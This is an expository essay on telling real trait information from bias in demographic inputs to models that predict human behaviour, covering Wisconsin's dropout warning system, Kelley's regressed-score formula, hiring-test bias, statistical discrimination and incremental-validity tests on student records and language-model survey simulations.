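# Telling Trait Information from Bias in Demographic Inputs to Models of Human Behaviour

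## Why can one demographic signal be read as information or as bias?

A model of human behaviour uses facts about a person to predict what that person will do, answer or score. Schools use such models to find pupils who may drop out, employers use them to assess job applicants, and market researchers use them in place of survey respondents. Many of these models use a demographic input, which is either a group label such as age, sex, race or education, or a feature that correlates with one, such as a name or a dialect. If the model gives that input any weight, two people who differ only in that input get different predictions. The gap may reflect a real difference between the two people that the other facts miss, or it may reflect a faulty record, a faulty questionnaire or a stereotype, and the size of the weight does not show which.

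Twice a year, Wisconsin sent its public schools a list of their pupils with a colour beside each name. Red meant a high risk of not graduating from high school on time. The model that assigned the colours, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), used test scores, attendance and disciplinary history, as well as race and whether a pupil qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, and that it was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. A spokesperson for the state's education department denied that the analysis was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems".

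Both sides had evidence, but neither side's evidence was decisive. In the year before the investigation, 94 percent of White students in Wisconsin graduated on time, against 71 percent of Black students, so race did carry information about graduation. But that gap does not show that race adds information once the model already has test scores and attendance. The unequal errors are not decisive because a model with no false assumptions can still err more often for one group when the groups' graduation rates differ.

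Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, raise the same dispute for universities by asking whether it is fair to flag a Black first-year student as at risk because earlier Black students dropped out more often. It may be fair, since the conditions that produced the old gap may well persist, and a model that uses them can direct help more accurately. But it could also be unfair to judge a new student by other people's records and pass on the stigma attached to them. This ethical disagreement rests on different guesses about why the model gives weight to race.

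### Constructs, proxies and irrelevant variance

The attribute that a score or prediction should reflect is its *construct*. Persistence, trust and socioeconomic status are constructs, and as Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress, nobody can observe them directly. Researchers infer them from *indicators*, which are things they can observe, such as answers to a questionnaire. A property of a person that they infer in this way is a *latent trait*. The simplest model of the link is

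observed score = trait + error.

Even a ruler fits this pattern, because the angle at which someone holds it adds error to every reading. If the errors average out to zero, the average of repeated measurements approaches the person's true height. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in a score, within a group, that is due to the trait and not to random error. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, random error accounts for 30 percent of the variance in its scores within that group.

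A *proxy* is a variable that someone uses, knowingly or not, in place of an unmeasured one. Income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status, but Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a wealthy artist with a low income, whose status would be underestimated. A demographic label can also be a proxy for anything missing from the data that tends to go with being older, female or a graduate.

The *outcome label* is the recorded value on which developers train and score a model. Tay, Woo and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, point out that this label is an observed score with the same faults as any other, although engineers often call it the ground truth. For example, a developer who wants to predict job performance may have only supervisors' reviews to train on (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Ground(less) Truth*).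 Measurement can therefore go wrong in both the features and the outcome.

Much of what goes wrong is known in psychological testing as *construct-irrelevant variance*. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes this as reliable variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct being measured. Making a test longer reduces random noise but not an irrelevant influence that acts on every question. Such an influence can make a test too hard for some people, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers score below what they know. It can also make a test too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a comprehension exercise.

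When the irrelevant demand affects one group more than another, the scores show a gap unrelated to the construct. Messick distinguishes such gaps from real group differences in the construct, and the same distinction applies to the weight a model gives to a demographic input. We can divide that weight into *construct-relevant signal*, which reflects real differences in the construct, and *construct-irrelevant bias*, which comes from anything else.

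A test can show unequal group averages without being biased in this sense, because an accurate test will show a gap where one exists. Tay and colleagues treat fairness as a broader, social question and accept that an employer who selects on an accurately measured trait may still be acting unfairly.

### Three ways of predicting behaviour

The oldest approach fits a statistical model to records and surveys. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), a large recent example, reports a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Entries were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model finds the people who had a child without raising many false alarms. On the survey data, a simple model with age, gender, education, partnership and existing children reached 0.25, while a model that used only people's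 stated intentions reached 0.64. The best entry reached 0.76.

Other models score people from their language, voice or face. Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond traditional interviews*, recorded 710 people in mock video interviews and trained models to predict their extraversion and conscientiousness. The models explained on average 32 percent of the variance in observers' ratings of these traits but only 12 percent of the variance in self-ratings, so their apparent accuracy depended heavily on which ratings were used as the outcome. The models also often amplified gender differences, in favour of women. This can happen even when a person's sex is not entered as an input, because voices and faces contain information about it.

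The newest approach is to have a large language model answer as a described person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model over 500 earlier answers from each of a large group of real people and compared its new answers with theirs on 164 outcomes. The correlation between the model's answers and the person's was 0.20 on average. It was 0.145 when the model had only 14 demographic facts, and 0.08 when it had no personal information. Demographics alone therefore gave more than half of the improvement over no personal information. In *BeliefSim*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict which claims a person would believe, and asked whether demographic inputs work as informative priors or as stereotypes.

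### One weight, four worlds

An invented example makes the problem exact. Suppose a college wants to predict how persistent its online learners will be. (The worry is realistic: in the university records that Yu and colleagues studied, 40.7 percent of online students had left within a year, against 16.9 percent of residential ones. Age was among the inputs, and it stayed there even in the version of the model that they called blind, because they had classed it with school grades and not with the protected attributes.)

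The college's model has two inputs, a persistence questionnaire with a reliability of 0.7 and a label that marks each learner as older or younger. The outcome label is a persistence rating that tutors enter at the end of the course. Trait and outcome share one scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each age group, and zero is the average of the younger learners. The model is

predicted persistence = 0.7 × questionnaire score + 0.15 × (1 if older, 0 if younger).

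If two learners give the same answers, the older one gets a prediction 0.15 higher. This modest difference is enough to move someone from the middle of their age group to about the 56th percentile. It could have at least four different explanations.

| World | Gap in the trait | Gap in the questionnaire | Gap in tutors' ratings | Weight on "older" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: real difference, noisy questionnaire | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
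| B: tutors overrate older learners | 0 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| C: questionnaire underrates older learners | 0 | −0.21 | 0 | +0.15 |
| D: false assumption in the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |

(Each gap is the older learners' average minus the younger learners' average.)

In world A, older learners really are more persistent, by half a standard deviation. The questionnaire picks up this difference, but its scores are noisy, so age provides further information about persistence, and all of the weight a model puts on age is construct-relevant signal.

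In World B, older and younger learners are equally persistent, but tutors record older learners as 0.15 more persistent than they are, perhaps because they read the same behaviour more generously in a 50-year-old. This is *label bias*, error in the outcome label that differs between groups. The model has learned this error, and because the college checks its predictions against the tutors' ratings, the biased predictions will look accurate. The same could happen with COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring criminal defendants. Jacobs and Wallach note that it counts a new arrest as reoffending, although some arrests are false and many crimes lead to no arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the outcome label will reflect that difference.

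In world C, the tutors are accurate and the questionnaire is biased. An older learner scores about 0.21 lower than an equally persistent younger one, maybe because the questions focus on habits more common among younger people. The questionnaire lacks *measurement invariance*, the condition that people with the same trait level have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. Self-reported height has a similar problem. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Correcting for this overstatement when estimating true height would mean subtracting more from men's reported heights than from women's.

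World D has no gap. A model fitted to these learners would give age a weight of zero, so the 0.15 must have come from outside the data, either from a developer's hunch or from an association that a language model picked up from its training text. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found errors of this type when they asked four language models to answer surveys as people with given demographics. In up to 41 percent of cases on questions about cultural values, the models produced divisions between groups that real respondents do not show.

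The distinction matters when someone proposes deleting the age term. Deleting it is right in worlds B and D, where it makes older learners' predictions 0.15 too high, but in worlds A and C deletion would leave those predictions 0.15 too low. In world C, the term's weight is construct-irrelevant because it doesn't reflect any difference in persistence, yet it corrects older learners' predictions for a defective questionnaire. It would be better there to fix the questions before dropping the term.

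Comparing the two age groups' average questionnaire scores and ratings is not enough to tell which world in the table applies, because real cases mix the worlds. Suppose the college finds that older learners are 0.5 higher on both the questionnaire and the tutors' ratings. World A fits these results exactly, but so does a college where the two groups are equally persistent, older learners rate themselves 0.5 too high, and their tutors, who share the same flattering idea of maturity, also rate them 0.5 too high. The averages, the spread and the fitted weight would be the same in both cases. Adding more learners from the same college would not help, because the data would still not include the trait itself.

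Published group differences can also be read as information or as bias. Tay and colleagues mention that women generally report more extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism than men, as an example of genuine differences a model might pick up. These differences may well be genuine, but the evidence is self-report, and the same figures would appear if men and women with identical personalities answered the questions differently.

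### Relevant to what?

All of this assumes the college knows what it means by persistence. Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". In one of his examples, heavy reading demands distort a test of subject knowledge, but they are relevant if the aim is to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and that knowledge. In another, skill at communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted in their standards.

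Suppose older learners finish more courses because they have quieter homes and steadier incomes. With the same data, the weight a model gives to age is bias if the construct is a disposition to keep going when the work gets hard, but signal if the construct is the chance of finishing this course under present conditions. Analysts therefore have to choose the construct before running any test, because once they have seen the results, they can nearly always find one that makes the weight seem justified.

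Much of the dispute over DEWS seems to be between people using two different constructs. As a forecast of who will graduate on time from Wisconsin's schools as they are, the model can reasonably include the effects of unequal schooling, and this is roughly what the state's spokesperson defended. A teacher who takes a red label as a judgement on the pupil's ability or effort is using a different construct, which should exclude those effects. According to The Markup, middle schools in the city of Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. Even a perfect forecast of graduation would not have identified which pupils were disruptive.

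## How can group membership improve a prediction when nothing is biased?

In world A of the college example, a learner's age improves the prediction only because the questionnaire is noisy. Suppose a younger learner scores 1.0, where the average for younger learners is 0. Their true level might be 0.8, with some good luck on the day, or 1.2, with some bad luck. Learners at 0.8 are more common than learners at 1.2, because 0.8 is closer to the average, so good luck is more likely and the best guess is below 1.0. An older learner who scores 1.0 probably also had some good luck, but less, since older learners average 0.5 and a true level near 1.0 is more common among them.

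### Kelley's formula

The statistician Truman Kelley worked out how far to pull a score towards the average of the person's group. Brennan (2012) discusses the result and its drawbacks in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*. In the derivation, X is the score, T is the trait and μ_G is the average of T in group G.

The score is X = T + error, and the error averages zero in each group, so the group's average score is also μ_G. The straight line that best predicts T from X has a slope equal to the covariance of T and X divided by the variance of X. If the error has nothing to do with the trait, that covariance is simply the variance of T, and the slope is

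variance of T ÷ variance of X = ρ,

which is the reliability. A best-fitting line always passes through the point where both variables are at their averages, and this fixes the rest:

best estimate of T = μ_G + ρ(X − μ_G) = ρX + (1 − ρ)μ_G.

The estimate is an average of the person's own score and the group's mean, weighted by the score's reliability. It equals the score when the reliability is 1 and the group's mean when the reliability is 0, because the score then carries no information.

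Now take two people with the same score, one from each group. If the questionnaire is equally reliable in both groups, ρX is the same for both people, and their estimates differ by

weight on the label = (1 − ρ) × (difference between the group means).

In world A this is (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 = 0.15, the weight in the college's model. With a reliability of 0.9 it would be 0.05, and with a perfect questionnaire it would be zero, although older learners would still be half a standard deviation more persistent. The weight is therefore a poor guide to the gap between the groups.

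The college could drop age and refit the model on the questionnaire alone. If it had equal numbers of older and younger learners, its predictions would on average be about 0.07 too low for the older learners and 0.07 too high for the younger ones.

### A missing trait

A label can earn weight even when the questionnaire is perfect, because persistence may not be the only trait that matters. Suppose the college wants to predict exam marks, which depend on persistence and on planning skill, and it has never measured planning. Age has no effect of its own. The true relationship is

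mark = a + b × persistence + c × planning + error.

The model can still partly guess a learner's planning skill from the inputs it has:

planning = d + p × persistence + g × (1 if older, 0 if younger) + remainder.

Here g is the gap in planning between an older and a younger learner who are equally persistent. Putting the second equation into the first gives persistence a weight of b + cp, and it gives the label

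weight on the label = c × g.

The label's weight equals the effect of the missing trait multiplied by the difference between groups in that trait when the other features are held fixed. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, where "bias" means only that the weight differs from the label's own effect, which is zero.

Suppose one standard deviation of planning skill adds 4 marks, and older learners are 0.6 standard deviations better at planning and 0.5 more persistent. Within each age group, learners who are one standard deviation more persistent are on average 0.4 standard deviations better at planning. Persistence accounts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the planning gap, which leaves 0.4. The label therefore gets a weight of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 marks. Using the whole gap of 0.6 would wrongly give 2.4.

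If the two age groups were equally good at planning, the remaining gap g would be 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the model would take 0.8 off older learners' predicted marks for planning, even though the groups do not differ in it. This happens because an older learner with a persistence of 0.5 is average for that group and so probably an average planner, while a younger learner with the same persistence is above average for their group and so probably a better planner than average.

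Kelley's formula is a special case of this one. The missing variable is true persistence, each point of it adds one point to the outcome, and the gap that remains at a fixed questionnaire score is 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.15. A longer persistence questionnaire would shrink the weight on group membership in Kelley's case, but it would not remove the 1.6 marks that come from planning.

The algebra also works for missing variables that are not traits. If the missing variable is the tutors' generosity towards a learner, and older learners get 0.15 more of it, the formula gives the label a weight of 0.15, as in world B. The formula explains how a label gains weight from an unmeasured variable, but an analyst has to find out what that variable is.

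### Unbiased tests that look biased

This problem arises in research on hiring tests. Psychologists usually check a test for bias by fitting a line in each group that predicts job performance from test scores, and they count the test as biased if the lines differ in slope or intercept. According to *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, by Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, forty years of such studies seemed to show that the slopes rarely differed but the minority group often had the lower intercept. A single line for everyone would then overpredict the minority group's performance. Researchers concluded that when tests were biased at all, they were biased in favour of minorities.

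In 1971 Robert Linn and Charles Werts used examples and graphs to argue that a perfectly fair test could produce this pattern. Suppose each point of true ability is worth β points of job performance in both groups. The employer sees only the noisy score, so the best prediction replaces true ability with Kelley's estimate:

predicted performance = βρX + β(1 − ρ)μ_G.

The last term moves the whole line up or down with the group's mean, so the group with the lower average ability gets the lower line. If β is 0.5, the reliability is 0.8 and the groups' means are one point apart, the lines are 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 points apart. Linn and Werts (1971) warned more generally, in *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement*, that researchers who adjust for other variables but ignore measurement error can reach the wrong conclusions. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gave two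 theorems on when intercepts can differ even though neither the test nor the performance measure is biased. Researchers can check the theorems' conditions with factor analysis, which treats several measures as indicators of a shared trait.

Aguinis and colleagues added their own proof and calculated how often a researcher would be misled. In their example, the test has a reliability of 0.80, the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart, and a fifth of the people belong to the minority. Group membership then explains only about 0.2 percent of the variance in performance beyond what the test explains. Yet researchers using a significance test with a nominal 5 percent false-positive rate would find a difference in intercepts in 11.7 percent of studies with 250 people and 45.8 percent of studies with 1,500.

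False alarms due to chance don't become more common as samples grow, so Aguinis and colleagues can't be quite right to attribute these findings to chance. The lines for observed scores do differ between the groups, and a single line would overpredict the performance of the lower-scoring group. But this doesn't show that the test measures the two groups differently.

### Employers with imperfect information

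Economists reached the same formula by asking why employers who dislike nobody might still treat two groups differently. They use the term *statistical discrimination* for treating people differently by group because of beliefs, right or wrong, about group differences. In 1972 Edmund Phelps described an employer who knows each applicant's group and a test score that measures skill with some error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, wrote out the employer's best estimate and noted that the weight on the score is what testing researchers call reliability.

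In their version, Aigner and Cain assume that employers know each group's true average, reasoning that firms that got it wrong would lose out to competitors. (Later research has found that such beliefs are often mistaken.) If Black workers' average skill is lower and the test is equally reliable for everyone, a Black applicant gets a lower estimate than a White applicant with the same score, as in world A. Aigner and Cain did not consider this economic discrimination, which they defined as pay out of line with productivity, because each group's average pay would still match its average productivity.

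Group membership can improve a prediction when the groups have the same average skill but the test is noisier for one of them. If both averages are 0 and the test's reliability is 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, an applicant who scores 2 gets an estimate of 1.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. An applicant who scores −2 gets −1.8 in the first and −1.2 in the second. The noisier test therefore lowers the estimates for high scorers in its group and raises them for low scorers. A model that adds one fixed amount for group membership would miss this, because the two effects cancel out and the fitted amount would be about zero, so the model would need a separate slope for each group.

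Phelps assumed that the test was more informative for Black workers. Aigner and Cain thought the opposite more plausible and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a college admissions exam, was a less reliable indicator of college grades for Black students than for White students. But such differences are hard to detect. Aguinis and colleagues re-examined a study of 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers in which test scores correlated 0.15 and 0.10 with supervisors' ratings. They estimated that the study had only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a difference in slopes of that size.

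Unequal precision matters most when an employer hires only from the top. Suppose skill follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the employer accepts anyone with an estimate above 1. About 15 percent of applicants pass in a group for which the test's reliability is 0.9, but only about 10 percent pass in a group for which it is 0.6. In Aigner and Cain's extreme case, the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, so an employer who wants above-average workers hires half of the first group and nobody from the second.

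A cautious employer may also pay less for a worker whose skill is harder to judge. Aigner and Cain called this economic discrimination, since equally able groups would get different average pay. But they doubted that it explained much, because wage gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent between people with the same schooling seemed too large to result from uncertainty about skill. Better information can also raise a group's average pay by helping employers give people tasks that suit them. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* that the classic result, in which better-measured groups earn more, depends on employers having accurate beliefs about those groups.

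### Right about the group, wrong about the person

In world A, a 22-year-old and a 50-year-old might both score 1.0 on the questionnaire. The model predicts 0.70 for the younger learner and 0.85 for the older one. If their true levels are 1.1 and 0.6, the model has put them in the wrong order. This wouldn't mean the model is faulty, because over many such pairs the younger learners would average 0.70 and the older ones 0.85, as predicted. But if the trait and the errors follow bell curves, the younger learner would be more persistent in about 42 percent of the pairs.

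Some of the error is systematic. Suppose both learners have a true level of 1.0 and take the questionnaire many times, and the college applies the formula to each attempt separately. Each learner's scores would average 1.0, but their estimates would average 0.70 and 0.85. Brennan calls such estimates biased in the statistician's sense, because they tend to be too low for people who score above their group's average and too high for people who score below it. But the estimates are closer to the truth overall, with an average squared error of 0.30 in this example, compared with 0.43 for the raw scores.

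In the model with unequal averages, workers from the group with the lower average are likewise paid less than equally skilled workers from the other group, at every level of skill. Aigner and Cain found this "profoundly disturbing", though they had declined to call it economic discrimination.

When groups differ in average trait level and the score is noisy, no weighting of score and group label can satisfy two reasonable requirements at once. The first is that people with the same estimate should have the same trait level on average, whatever their group, and Kelley's formula meets it. The second is that people with the same trait level should get the same estimate on average, whatever their group. The raw score meets this requirement, but Kelley's formula does not.

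The estimate also depends on which group is used. Brennan observes that a person has, in theory, as many of these estimates as subgroups they belong to. Suppose the 50-year-old works night shifts, and older learners on night shifts average only 0.1. If the questionnaire is as reliable for them as for everyone else, the estimate falls from 0.85 to 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. Each figure is a correct average for the group it describes. The estimate based on the narrower group uses more information, but the college may have too few such learners to know their average well.

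### Where the group gap comes from

Kelley's formula uses the difference between the group averages, whatever its cause. Older learners might be more persistent because of experience, because less persistent people of their age never enrolled, or because the younger learners are worn out by paid work. The right weight would be 0.15 in every case. A rational weight on age is therefore no evidence that the gap is innate, and it does not make the gap fair. Aigner and Cain traced lower average skills among Black workers mainly to discrimination before they entered the labour market, such as in schooling. Even an employer who estimated skills accurately would carry the effects of that discrimination into wages.

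The gap also might not last. If the college recruited more widely and the difference in persistence fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the right weight on group membership would fall to 0.06. The model would overrate older learners by 0.09 until somebody refitted it.

A non-zero weight also doesn't prove bias, since world A has one without any bias. The formula can't show that a model is unbiased either, because it requires the groups' true averages, which the college doesn't have. Aigner and Cain considered a test that marks one group down by a constant amount and called the error inconsequential, because a simple adjustment would make the groups comparable again. An employer can make that adjustment only if it knows the size of the error. Aigner and Cain suggested that employers could measure workers' real skill by evaluating their performance after hiring, but that measure is only as accurate as the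 evaluations.

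## Does the demographic input add accuracy to the other features?

The college can test whether knowing a learner's age helps to predict the tutors' ratings, even though it cannot look up how persistent older and younger learners really are. Psychologists call the gain in accuracy from adding one input to those already in use *incremental validity*. To measure it, the college fits its model once with age and once without, then compares the two versions' errors on learners who were not in the training data. It needs new learners because an extra input nearly always improves a model's fit to its training data, even if that input is pure noise.

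### How the test works

For a numerical outcome such as a rating, the error is usually the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. For a yes-or-no outcome such as dropping out, *log-loss* is a good choice. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. If the model gives dropping out an 80 percent probability, the log-loss is 0.22 if the person drops out and 1.61 if they don't. Log-loss changes when a forecast moves from 60 to 70 percent, but a count of correct answers doesn't, because the more likely answer stays the same.

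Whatever the measure,

gain = average error without age − average error with age.

If both versions are the best possible for their inputs, the gain in log-loss equals the information that age provides about the outcome label once the other features are known. For a linear model and squared error, the gain has a simple form:

gain = (weight on the label)² × (variance in the label that the other features cannot predict).

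Suppose half of the learners are older and the tutors' ratings contain no random error. The age label then has a variance of 0.25, and in world A the questionnaire can predict only about 0.01 of that, leaving 0.24. Knowing a learner's age therefore cuts the error by 0.15² × 0.24 = 0.0054 out of a total of 0.30, which is less than 2 percent.

| World | Error with age | Error without age |
|---|---|---|
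| A: real difference, noisy questionnaire | 0.3000 | 0.3054 |
| B: tutors overrate older learners | 0.3000 | 0.3056 |
| C: questionnaire underrates older learners | 0.3000 | 0.3056 |
| D: false assumption in the model | 0.3113 | 0.3000 |

Age makes the predictions worse only in world D. In the other three worlds it improves accuracy by almost the same amount, and the college can't use the differences in the fourth decimal place because they depend on gaps it doesn't know. In world B the gain comes entirely from the tutors' bias. The college can therefore use the test to detect a false assumption, but not to distinguish a real difference in persistence from a faulty record or a faulty questionnaire.

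To detect world D, the college has to test the model it uses, with its weight of 0.15 on age. Refitting the model to the college's own learners would hide the problem, because the weight on age would fall to about zero. In worlds A to C, the college should refit the version without age. Deleting the age term without refitting would raise the error in world A by 0.011, twice the increase after refitting, because the remaining weights would not have been adjusted.

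With gains this small, the college must compare the two versions on the same learners. For each learner, it subtracts one version's squared error from the other's, then averages the differences and puts a confidence interval around that average. In world A, if errors follow a bell curve, the college needs about 850 unseen learners for an even chance that a 95 percent interval will exclude zero. Testing each version on a separate sample would require nearly 50,000 learners per sample for the same chance, because some learners are much harder to predict than others and only the paired comparison cancels out that variation.

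### Four sets of student records

Researchers in educational data mining ran the test on four public datasets: 12,411 engineering students in Colombia, 1,044 course records from Portuguese secondary schools, 480 school pupils, mostly from Kuwait and Jordan, and 22,437 adults on online courses in Britain. The models predicted exam scores, grades or whether someone would pass. The demographic features varied by dataset and included gender, age, region and parents' education. The study-related features included earlier marks, absences and clicks on course material. The researchers used a linear or logistic model and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and tested each on five held-out portions of the data in turn.

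That gives eight comparisons between study-related features alone and study-related features plus demographics. Removing the demographics made predictions slightly worse in three, slightly better in two and no different to two decimal places in the other three. The clearest loss was in Colombia, where the linear model's typical error rose from 14.35 points to 14.47. Demographics on their own cut the error there from 23.11 to 20.53, but earlier test scores already contained most of the information they provided.

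All of these differences were smaller than the standard deviation across the five test portions. That is a strict test, because a difficult portion lowers the accuracy of both versions of the model. The Colombian loss appeared with both kinds of model and may well be real.

The researchers proposed several mechanisms. If an admissions committee prefers men to equally qualified women, gender affects the outcome directly, and dropping it lowers accuracy. If letters of recommendation praise women for compassion and men for ability, the letters already carry the effect of gender, so dropping gender barely lowers accuracy. Group membership can also distort a feature without affecting the outcome, as in world C. Dropping group membership then makes the predictions both less accurate and more biased. In a very small group, a model can give weight to a chance pattern.

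From this they concluded that the recorded outcome is probably biased when leaving out demographics does lower accuracy. This doesn't follow, because in worlds A and C the record is accurate and removing age still lowers accuracy.

### Removing demographics from a language model's prompt

With a language model, researchers usually delete the demographic facts from the prompt instead of refitting the model. The result then depends on how the model uses those facts as well as on how informative they are.

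In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine models predict how 1,000 real people would answer questions about sharing their data, for a total of 9,400 person-question pairs. They tested every combination of three kinds of information about each person: demographics, experience with AI tools, and stated attitudes to privacy. Only three of the five source studies had published demographics. On those three, the models matched 40.7 percent of answers on average when given all three kinds of information, 4.7 points more than when given none. Demographics alone gave the smallest gain of the three, which Flemings and Annavaram call negligible.

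A demographic input that barely improves predictions by itself can still improve them when combined with other features. In world C, older and younger learners get the same ratings on average, so age by itself predicts nothing. Age helps only when the model also has the questionnaire, whose error it corrects. The relevant comparison is between a model with all the inputs and a model with all of them except demographics.

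*PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) allows that comparison. Qadri and colleagues asked 1,095 Americans to rate their reactions to public health posters on nine-point scales, and trained a language model that also accepts images on some of the responses. Given only demographics, the trained model predicted the exact rating 30.64 percent of the time. Given a personality profile and a measure of how far people feel in control of events, it reached 32.50 percent. Adding demographics to these raised accuracy to 33.49 percent, a gain of about one percentage point, for which the paper gives no uncertainty interval. The effect varied by question. With demographics added, exact matches rose by 5.3 points for how concerned a poster made people, but fell by 1.7 points for how harmful they thought the behaviour was.

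They also removed demographic facts one at a time and concluded that education mattered most. That holds if a prediction within two points of the true rating counts as correct, since removing education then lowered accuracy by 1.29 percentage points. When only exact matches count, removing education raised accuracy by 0.05 points, while removing religion, gender or race lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The ranking of these facts is not reliable because the differences are small and reported without uncertainty intervals.

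In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain gave their opinion on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Language models then predicted each person's final opinion on a five-point scale. The researchers removed demographics, personality or both from the prompts of three models, but always kept the person's initial opinion. Without demographics, the average gap between human and predicted opinions widened from 0.055 to 0.083 for one model and narrowed for the other two, from 0.118 to 0.112 and from 0.011 to 0.003.

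The measure lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, so this lack of a consistent effect is weaker evidence than it seems. The model with the gap of 0.011 was off by 0.82 points for a typical answer. A demographic fact could make many individual predictions better or worse without changing the average gap. The human data from Pohl and colleagues are more informative. Apart from one contrast between part-time and full-time workers, no demographic or personality measure clearly predicted how people changed their minds, so the models probably had little to gain from these measures. Yet the changes predicted by one model, GPT-5.2, did vary with ethnicity and qualifications. That looks like world D, although with so many predictors a few such links could appear by chance.

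The study with the best statistics, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), tested the reverse: whether other features add accuracy to demographic inputs. It used a survey of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain to compare two versions of a language model. One received seven demographic facts about each person, and the other received the same facts and about 175 of the person's survey answers. The comparison covered 5,461 people and 15 questions on subjects such as retirement and health. The researchers measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares for each answer, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Adding the survey answers reduced this error from 0.422 to 0.280, with a 95 percent interval of 0.131 to 0.152 for the improvement.

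The interval comes from resampling people with replacement 5,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. Garzón and colleagues resampled people rather than single answers because one person's answers are related, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. But both versions had the demographics, so the result shows what 175 answers add to seven demographic facts. Measuring what the seven facts add to the answers would require a version with the answers alone.

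In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested what demographics add to other features by having models predict a person's survey answers from eight earlier ones, with or without 15 demographic facts about that person. One American survey supplied 1,000 people and 63 questions to predict, and another supplied 1,513 people and 27 questions. They scored the probability given to every possible answer, so small shifts counted. Demographics added little to the prediction of individual answers. A randomly chosen person's demographics brought no improvement for the typical model, so the small gain seems to come from facts about the right person rather than from having any profile in the prompt.

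### Why the gain depends on the task

Demographic inputs can improve a model's accuracy only if they add information that the other inputs lack. In the poster experiment, the trained model predicted the exact rating 78 percent of the time when given the same person's other reactions to the same poster, so little remained for demographics to explain. Similarly, a person's initial opinion leaves less for demographics to add when the task is to predict their final one. The order of adding inputs matters for the same reason. In the digital-twin experiment described earlier, the 14 demographic facts helped noticeably, but they were the first information the model received about each person. They would probably have added much less after 500 survey answers.

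The outcome must also vary between groups. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) propose that descriptions of people help most on questions where answers vary widely. If nearly everyone agrees, a language model's default answer is already right, and extra facts can only make it less accurate. However, they note that research on people labelling texts suggests the opposite, with descriptions working better where the labellers agreed.

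A demographic input can add accuracy only if people's answers vary, but variation doesn't guarantee a gain. If every age group splits evenly over a question, answers vary as much as they can, yet knowing someone's age doesn't help predict their answer. The gain depends on how much of the variation is between groups, which is often very little. Fröhling and colleagues cite earlier work in which such personal characteristics usually explained less than 10 percent of the variance in people's judgements of texts.

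### When the result misleads

A model can use group membership even when adding the demographic label does not improve its accuracy. Suppose the college in world B gives its model every answer to the questionnaire instead of a total score. If those answers reveal a learner's age, the model can learn the tutors' bias without the label, and adding the label will gain nothing. Among the pupils from Kuwait, Jordan and elsewhere, the linear model was equally accurate with and without demographics. The least favoured group received favourable predictions on average 33 percent as often as the most favoured group when the model had demographics, and 54 percent as often when it did not. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in performance, but the other features clearly still carried information about group membership.

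A language model can also fail to use an informative input. Garzón and colleagues used a language model given 175 answers to predict whether people expected to be working full-time after 63. Its predictions correlated 0.28 with the real responses, while a conventional statistical model trained on the survey reached 0.44. So demographics may be informative even when a language model gains nothing from them. Wang and colleagues check for this by fitting a logistic regression to the same inputs. If the regression gains accuracy from demographics and the language model doesn't, the language model is failing to use them.

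Misuse is harder to spot when accuracy rises. If the right weight on age is 0.15 and the rest of the formula is correct, any weight between 0 and 0.30 gives a smaller error than leaving age out. A model could therefore exaggerate a real difference to nearly twice its size and still pass the test. Above 0.30 it would fail, even though older learners in world A really are more persistent. So a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the weight is wrong, but not that the groups are alike.

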